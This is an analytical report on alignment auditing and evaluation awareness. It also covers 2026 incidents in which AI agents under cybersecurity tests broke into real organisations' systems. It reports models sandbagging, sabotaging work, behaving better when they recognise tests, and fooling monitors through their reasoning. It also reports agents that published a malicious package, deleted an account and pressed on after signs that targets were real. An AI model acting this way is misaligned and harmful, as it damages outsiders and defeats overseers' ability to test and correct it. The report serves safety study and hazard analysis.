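Two of these tools made the auditor worse. Under the honesty tool, models often produced false confessions of misalignment, which led the auditor to pursue false leads. Auditors that read the summaries asked the model about a third as many questions of their own, and half of these auditors used their questions to test ideas from the summaries. A hazard team that starts from someone else's checklist may have the same problem.

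The averages also conceal large differences between behaviours. Each figure here is the number of successes in 64 investigations:

| Hidden behaviour | Chat alone | Chat plus summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds information from users who might harm animals | 60 | 37 |
| Agrees with users who are wrong | 17 | 41 |

The two approaches are good at finding different things, much as FMEA and SWIFT found different risks in the London clinics. The summaries more than doubled the chance of finding the second behaviour, though they look useless if only the overall rates, 35.5% and 30.9%, are compared.

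Adding auditors helps little when their method rarely detects the behaviour, and changing the method can help far more. One set of models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely revealed this, and none of the tools that examine internal activity helped. A different tool had the model write the user's side of the conversation, and the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the auditor the clue it needed. With this tool, the auditor succeeded in 15 of 16 investigations of one such model and 14 of 16 of another.

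Auditors sometimes misinterpreted even good evidence. One model grew more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, and the summaries described this directly, but auditors mistook it for flattery.

### Models that underperform on purpose

All 56 of those models had some hidden behaviour, so an auditor could not wrongly flag a model that had none. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that did allow this mistake, run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. One team prepared five models, and another tried to work out which ones were sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse in tests than they could. Two were sandbagging and three were not, although two of those three had distracting habits such as switching languages while reasoning.

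The auditing team of three or four people spent up to 160 person-hours in the first phase reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and examining internal activity. They classified one model correctly. They wrongly suspected all three honest models, and wrote that they were "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two sandbagging models.

In the second phase, the auditors had 80 more person-hours and could train the models on up to 16 correct examples for each test. They now correctly identified Cedar as a sandbagger and one of the honest models as honest, but they lost confidence in their correct verdict on the other sandbagger. They finished with two of five right, compared with the three they would have gotten by calling every model honest.

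The team had better evidence than its verdicts reflected. A detector that read internal activity correctly flagged one sandbagger, but it also gave false alarms, and the auditors didn't trust it. Analysis after the game suggested that the auditors would probably have caught the second sandbagger too with more time for training.

Training on a single correct example restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved honest models too, so it was an unreliable way to tell the two kinds apart. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use such training to remove any sandbagging before they measure a model's abilities. This is sensible because developers can do it without first deciding which models are sandbagging. The game had only one auditing team and ten models, including those in a practice round, so it is too small to give a general detection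 rate.

### Saboteurs that did not hide

Auditors do much better when a model does not try to hide what it is doing. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic trained three models to sabotage the company's own work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two models it had not trained to sabotage. With the help of an automated auditor, a researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits correctly identified which of the five were saboteurs within two hours.

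The automated auditor alone exposed only one of the three sabotaging models. It produced about 2,100 test conversations per audit run and almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations. But it left this out of its overall reports on the other two models, and those models' average scores looked no worse than those of the models that did not sabotage. The researcher found the evidence by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. The missed doses in the London hospitals got lost in a similar way.

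An auditor can also report problems that do not exist. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) first rewarded an automated auditor for findings that looked concerning, and later for correctly identifying planted behaviours. Under these rewards, auditors learned to manufacture alarming results or to state conclusions they had not established. The researchers then had a judge compare pairs of investigations, and included models with no planted behaviour. After this training, a small model audited about as well as a much larger one and raised few false alarms.

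Asking a model about its aims is also unreliable. The models in *AuditBench* had learned not to confess, and a model without a planted objective may confess falsely. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that an ordinary Llama model did so on 4 of 22 questions about hidden aims.

### A common cause across safeguards

Some failures occur whether or not anyone is watching. A faulty gauge sticks with or without an inspector in the control room, and the CoinRun agent ran past the coin when testers moved it. More tests of the right kind make such failures easier to find. But a purchasing assistant that behaves well whenever an order looks like part of an audit could pass a hundred audits as easily as one, so its owner would learn almost nothing new from the later ones.

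This makes recognising tests a common cause of failure across the safeguards, with its own branch in a fault tree:

```
Hidden aim goes undetected
└── OR
    ├── Model recognises the checks and behaves well in all of them
    └── AND
        ├── Safety tests miss it
        ├── Human auditors miss it
        └── Automated auditors miss it
```

As with common causes in nuclear plants, a company that leaves out the upper branch could badly underestimate the total.

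A HAZOP team could do something useful about this without knowing what the hidden aim is. It could go down the safeguards column and ask which entries would still work if the model recognised every test:

| Safeguard | Would it still work? |
|---|---|
| More test questions of the same kind | No |
| A second team of auditors who chat with the model | Probably not |
| Tools that read internal activity | Possibly, since they don't rely on what the model chooses to say |
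| A search of the training data | Yes, if the data contains the cause |
| Limits on what the model may do | Yes, within those limits, whatever its aim |

These answers are judgements, and no experiment has confirmed all of them. They are still a reason for a company to spend its next month of work on one of the last three rows of the table instead of the first.

### What models do when they recognise a test

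This argument matters only if models can recognise tests, and they increasingly can. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 records from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by how often it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested scored higher than the company's older ones.

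Li and colleagues measured what models can do when asked, but not how often they think about being tested without a prompt to do so. Anthropic has some evidence on how often this happens from its tool for putting a model's internal activity into words. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, the tool showed signs 16% of the time that Claude suspected a test, although Claude never wrote this down. The figure was 26% for a popular set of programming problems and under 1% for real conversations.

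*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to doing so nearly as often as American models. In a real audit, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model so often said it was being tested.

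The evidence is mixed on whether models that recognise a test behave differently because of it. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1% in how often they complied with requests, and another in which saying "this is a test" had little effect on what models did. But *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments in which reasoning about being in a test reduced covert actions, and removing that reasoning could increase them.

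The newest models may be more sensitive to signs that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line that described it as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The work covered one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

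In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI studied how agents respond to warnings and restrictions during long tasks, and found a gap in the opposite direction. All six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. The correct purpose shifted its success rate substantially one way, and an incorrect purpose shifted it the other way.

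The two results may be compatible, because Fable 5.2 was told both that it was taking a benchmark and what the benchmark measured. If so, a model that knows it is being tested is less of a danger than one that correctly guesses what the testers want to see. A model that guesses wrong can look worse than it is, as OpenAI's models seem to have done. That is a nuisance but not deception, which would require the model to do better in tests than in real use.

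Companies could help by reporting how much evaluation awareness changes a model's behaviour, and in which direction. Anthropic reports that in 43% of audit conversations with Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge with access to internal readings found that the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. The share for three slightly older models was between 32% and 36%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic does not estimate how the model's behaviour changed. The objection is fair, because the 43% figure is consistent with the audit making the model look much safer than it is, or slightly more dangerous.

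### Whether planted aims are a fair test

All the success rates from these games are for finding aims that researchers planted, and aims that arise naturally may be easier or harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model, so a planted behaviour may stand out more than one that developed gradually. In their results, the average success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours.

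Szablewski and colleagues tested this objection more directly. They trained 61 small models to have harmless quirks, such as preferring Italian food or bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that each quirk appeared about equally often. The results from four tools for reading internal activity still varied widely with the training method. The tools often did worse when the researchers worked the quirk into the model's normal training, which is closer to how a natural fault would arise.

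Other planted faults may be harder to find than natural ones. In the UK game, skilled people were trying to defeat the auditors. Taylor and colleagues accept that a model that came to sandbag by accident might be easier to catch, for example because its strategy might show in its written reasoning. They add that it could also be harder to catch if it adapted to what the auditors tried.

One reply is to use many kinds of planted model, as *AuditBench* does, because nobody knows which kind future models will resemble. Another is to check how natural the planted models are. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes measuring how often a model shows the planted behaviour, whether it has kept its general abilities, and whether its writing and internal activity still look normal. According to that paper, Marks and colleagues reported only the first of these. Even so, *Would this change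 your answer?* (2026) describes it as unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours helps equally with natural ones.

Anthropic reports that one of its automated auditors found several behaviours in Claude Opus 4 before release that nobody had planted, including a tendency to drift into a state the company calls "spiritual bliss". In a separate test, the same auditor found seven of ten planted behaviours. Nobody can calculate the corresponding share for Opus 4, because nobody knows how many behaviours the audit missed.

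## AI agents that reached real systems during tests in 2026

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google each reported misbehaviour that nobody had planted, in which their models entered the computer systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests.

Anthropic has published by far the most detail. Its tests were capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for their developers. In these exercises, a model gets a fictional scenario and has to retrieve a piece of secret text, the "flag", from a target machine. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open. The prompts also didn't specify which systems were off limits. The safeguards that normally stop Claude from hacking were off, which is standard because these tests are meant to measure everything a model can do.

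### Four exercises and one open connection

Anthropic's assessment of September 2026 covers four incidents, each with a different model.

The earliest incident was in January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target, which made the exercise impossible. It tried to end the task, but the command didn't work, and seven later attempts also failed. Between attempts, it looked for the flag elsewhere, entered an outside organisation's machine and read one person's personal information.

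Claude Opus 4.7's task was to attack a fictional company with almost the same name as a real one. When it couldn't get the flag from the intended target, it found the real company online and attacked that instead. It did so in four runs, and in the most aggressive one it downloaded user records and deleted an account.

An internal research model lost its target machine after 24 hours because somebody had set the machine to switch off at that point. While looking for it, the model reached the internet, tested whether the internet was real, and concluded that it was a sealed copy. The model broke into one company's system, but later recognised the company's name and stopped.

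Anthropic considers the case of Claude Mythos 5 the most worrying. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. PyPI removed the package within an hour. Early in the run, the model had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then decided the internet was simulated.

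Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular noticed these incidents at the time. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models had broken out of a sealed test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) recounts that the company began searching its own records two days later. Within a day it had found three of the incidents among 141,006 test runs. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed.

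That search missed a batch of records, so the January incident was discovered only in August, while staff were collecting records for METR, an independent evaluator. A final search of about 481 million records found no other case as serious.

### How Anthropic's verdict changed

In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had been given false information, and it was arguably reasonable for them to mistake real systems for simulated ones.

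By September, Anthropic had found two faults in the models as well. They showed biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in whatever way let them carry on, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic also admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they had written. It still found no sign that the models had pursued goals of their own or tried to hide anything.

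The evidence for bias is good, at least for Mythos 5. The researchers showed fresh copies of the model the results of its actions one at a time, and the copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model had said so about 1% of the time. Part of that gap is reasonable, because only the original model had a prompt saying there was no internet.

The model's behavior in a second experiment is harder to excuse. The researchers returned to the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan and added clearer signs that the internet was real. The share of replies that acknowledged the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the added signs.

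September's account of the internal research model is less favourable than July's, which praised the model for stopping unprompted. When the researchers replayed the run from the moment the model recognised the company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If that chance were the same and independent for every further ten actions, the model would have needed about 120 more actions to have an even chance of stopping, but if its decisions were closely linked, it might never have stopped.

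### Meta, Google and ordinary websites

Ortutay (2026) reports in *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* that a Meta model was also accidentally given internet access during Irregular's testing and exploited a weakness in another company's service. Meta promised to report on the incident once it finished investigating.

The Google incidents happened in May. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Gemini broke into three companies' systems during an exercise run by Irregular. The exercise included a fictional company with the same name as a real one. Kerns (2026) writes in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that Gemini reportedly retrieved no information, and attributes the incident to human error.

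That may be right, since Gemini is said to have stopped as soon as it realised that the companies were real. But Anthropic first said much the same about its internal model, and only the replays suggested that the model had stopped by luck. Google's account would be more convincing if a similar experiment supported it.

A closed connection would not have prevented every incident that summer. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave models from Anthropic and OpenAI internet access during its own tests. Ortutay reports that one agent invented online identities to pressure a real person to approve malicious code.

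In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described more cases on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form that it should not have, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around the limits of its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic says these cases had minimal impact and were much less severe than the earlier ones.

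The October cases are informative because the tasks had nothing to do with hacking. A Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), lists web searches, scientific analysis, filling in forms and collecting data. Most of the cases involved what Anthropic calls persistence, in which Claude couldn't finish a task as given and worked around the restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it had checked its safeguards. In September, it had thought the misbehaviour in the four incidents was unlikely to arise in ordinary use. The October cases show the same reluctance to give up, but they were less serious and so don't refute that view.

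### Whether anyone had analysed the hazard

Neither Anthropic's accounts of the incidents nor the press reports about Meta and Google mention a HAZOP, FMEA, STPA or similar study of the test environments. One of the companies, or Irregular, may have carried out such a study without publishing it.

The closest published document is a pilot risk report in which Anthropic (2025) argued that its models of summer 2025 posed no significant risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. Even if that argument is correct, the company's hazard analysis could still lack an entry for a test that someone forgot to isolate from real systems.

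Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security effort that began in April and eventually involved about 150 product engineers. The work included setting the company's computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Anthropic acknowledges that the effort overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all", and that the tests had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

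### The methods applied backwards

The rows below are this report's own exercise, written with the outcome known. For STPA, a simple control diagram is enough:

```
Anthropic ──── orders the tests ────► Irregular
    │                                     │
    │ writes the prompt                   │ configures the network
    ▼                                     ▼
 Claude ───────── acts on ───────► exercise machines
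```

One company wrote the sentence about internet access, and another configured the network that sentence described. The diagram shows no report to either company on whether the network was sealed. An STPA team would look for this kind of missing feedback.

Each entry in the table is followed by the level it reaches.

| Hazard | HAZOP | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open connection | AS WELL AS + "model reaches the exercise machines": it reaches the internet too, because nobody checked the settings (mechanism and test) | Part "network settings": outgoing traffic gets through (mechanism and test) | Irregular starts the exercise unsealed, because each company relies on the other to check (mechanism and test) |
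| False belief about the surroundings | OTHER THAN + "prompt describes the network": the prompt rules out internet access, but the model has it (mechanism and test) | Step "write the prompt": its statement about the network is wrong (mechanism and test) | Model attacks a real system, because it was told that nothing real was within reach (mechanism and test) |
| Disregard of contrary evidence | No entry, unless somebody has written down what the model should do if it finds itself online | Part "model": misjudges its surroundings (class) | Model continues after receiving signs that the target is real (class) |
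| Late detection | LATE + "staff stop the run": nobody is watching while it happens (mechanism and test) | Step "review the records": covers only a sample, after the run has ended (mechanism and test) | Nobody orders a stop in time, because no alarm reports outgoing traffic (mechanism and test) |

The open connection is an ordinary engineering hazard. A team could add it to a hazard table without knowing anything about language models, and could test for it by trying to reach an outside address from every machine before each run. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, McKerchar of the security company Sophos makes a similar point about the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, arguing that security fundamentals three decades old still decide the outcome.

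An FMEA team might have found the connection but scored its risk too low. Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. A team scoring a single run would call that chance remote. But if every run carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one break-in across all the runs would be more than 99%, so the team would need to score the whole programme of tests.

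The false belief follows from the same mistake, so the same check would have revealed it. It deserves its own row because a team could easily list "prompt says there is no internet access" as a safeguard. That statement is true only while the network is sealed. Once the seal fails, it gives the model a reason to treat real systems as fake, so the supposed safeguard makes matters worse when it is needed. Anthropic now asks its partners to write boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), which stay valid when the configuration is wrong, rather than as claims about the environment.

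The harmless timed session suggested for the coding agent would also work here to check for late detection, if the session contacted an outside address. Before July, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews after the fact and on only a sample of its evaluation records, so it might never have noticed such a session.

### What a team would need to know about the model

The table's third hazard is different. HAZOP has nothing to work on, because it needs a stated intention and apparently nobody had stated one. If a model supposedly cannot get online, there seems to be no need to decide what it should do when it does. STPA does better because it treats the model as a controller and asks how it might respond to correct feedback. But "the model continues after receiving signs that the target is real" doesn't explain why it would, and the reason varied between models:

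| Model | How it treated the real systems | What changed its behaviour in replays |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Explained away the evidence that they were real | A plain statement that a host was on the public internet ended the original plan, though in 22% of replays the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing |
| Opus 4.7 | Recognised that they were real, but assumed that it had permission | A notice forbidding access cut the rate of action against the company from about 69% to 23%, and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero |
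| Internal research model | Tested them and reached the wrong conclusion | An option to quit without penalty, which it always took soon after its target disappeared |
| Early Opus 4.6 | Assumed that they belonged to the exercise, but never called them simulated | Not tried |

A team that considered only the Mythos 5 mechanism would have tested whether a model recognises that a system is real. Opus 4.7 would have passed that test and still attacked. It had recognised from the start that the company was real, so its behaviour hardly changed when the researchers showed it evidence that the company had existed for years.

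An engineer who has never worked with these models could not choose between these mechanisms. Somebody familiar with the models might have had a chance, because Anthropic had already described milder forms of both faults in the documents it publishes with new models. For example, Claude Mythos Preview had recklessly searched for users' login details. But a fair grader has to check when each document was published. Mythos Preview was still in training in February, so a team that analysed the January exercise could not have read about it.

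The model's tendency to continue what it has started also matters, and is hard to predict without experiments. During the attack, the researchers reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were allowed. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier.

This casts some doubt on the most obvious remedy, stating the limits in the prompt. Anthropic thinks a clear prompt would probably have kept Claude off the internet, and it may be right, because a model that has not yet started an attack has no tendency to continue one. But the Mythos 5 run lasted nearly 1,900 actions, and one sentence in the prompt may not remain effective for that long. A team that recommends a clearer prompt should also test it over a run of that length.

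The model's reasoning can also defeat a second safeguard, monitoring. When Anthropic later ran one of its monitors on the records, it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. But the monitor caught the internal research model's incident only because that model had eventually written about the harm it was causing. A company would do better to run the monitor both with and without the reasoning, since neither version would have caught both incidents.

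A test for the third hazard is quite easy to build once somebody thinks of it. Anthropic had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. When it did, using an automated auditor that tried to provoke bad behaviour, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. At that rate, three runs would almost certainly have revealed the problem.

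It is less clear what the result means, because in every harmful run the model correctly treated something about the simulated situation as fake. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer, did something severely harmful in about a third of runs, but this doesn't show how often they would do so if the systems were real.

### How much of this is hindsight

Hindsight bias is the tendency to find an event more predictable once it has happened. The table above took little effort to write, and nine of its twelve cells reach the highest level. A real team in December 2025 would not have known which four hazards to put in the first column.

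The team would also have faced many details that looked equally harmless. A fictional company shared a real one's name, a target switched off after 24 hours, and a command for giving up did not work. Each of these helped cause a different incident. Listing every such detail would have filled hundreds of rows, most of which would never have mattered. But the team didn't need to predict any of them, because sealing the network would have protected outsiders from all four models. A row about a barrier therefore depends much less on hindsight than a row about the particular way an agent comes to test it.

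A HAZOP team might have raised one of those details anyway. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours of active work, so a team that combined the guide word MORE with "length of run" could have asked what happens when a run outlasts its target.

Even people who know the outcome can write a row that is slightly wrong. Anthropic now asks partners to confirm before a test that the exercise can be solved, because agents tend to look elsewhere when it can't. The check is sensible, but two of the exercises would probably have passed it, because the internal research model's target disappeared only after the run began and Opus 4.6 broke its own target partway through. Somebody would have to repeat the check during the run or give the model a working way to quit.

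Hindsight also affects what counts as the right answer. In early August, a grader using Anthropic's first account would have given a hypothetical worksheet nearly full marks for identifying the open connection. Six weeks later, the same worksheet would have had a serious gap, because Anthropic had become more concerned about how the models had reasoned. METR's investigation may change the right answer again.

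The exercises as they stood before January 2026 would suit a blind test with several teams, but it would now be hard to find security engineers who have not heard about the incidents.

### A shared blind spot or a neglected hazard

The open connection at the three companies is closer to one missed hazard than to three separate ones. Irregular's spokesperson told Sabin that the Gemini incident involved the same security issues as those at the other companies. One supplier's mistake reached several customers, much as a shared cause can disable several safeguards in a plant.

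The customers could still have checked, and at least one of them had probably thought of the hazard. Anthropic's prompts stated that there was no internet access, so somebody had decided that there shouldn't be any. Anthropic was also blocking outgoing traffic on its own computers that spring. Sabin cites a source who said that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, which left it unclear how the tests were supposed to run. The best reading is that everybody knew about the hazard and each party assumed that another had dealt with it. Thinking of more hazards would not have helped much, but a worksheet naming the person responsible for checking that the tests had no internet access might have.

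Persistence was also a known hazard. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic developed impossible training tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting that it could not complete them. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without. The version trained without them did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it and now believes that leaving the tasks out was a mistake.

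The company had some reason to leave out tasks that reward giving up, since there was weak evidence that they made the model lazy and little evidence that they helped. An FMEA of the training process could have listed leaving them out as a possible failure. Changing the decision would also have required a test sensitive enough to distinguish a model trained with the tasks from one trained without them, and the alignment tests of the time were not sensitive enough.

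The combination of mixed signals and an impossible task comes closest to a real blind spot, because Anthropic says its testing did not anticipate it. It is unknown whether Meta and Google also missed it, since neither has published a comparable account of its earlier tests.

Records from before the incidents would be better evidence on this than any exercise done afterwards. They might include contracts that specify who verifies the network, or an old worksheet that lists the hazard but assigns it to nobody. METR's agreement with Anthropic lets employees share confidential information, so METR's investigators can at least ask who was supposed to check.
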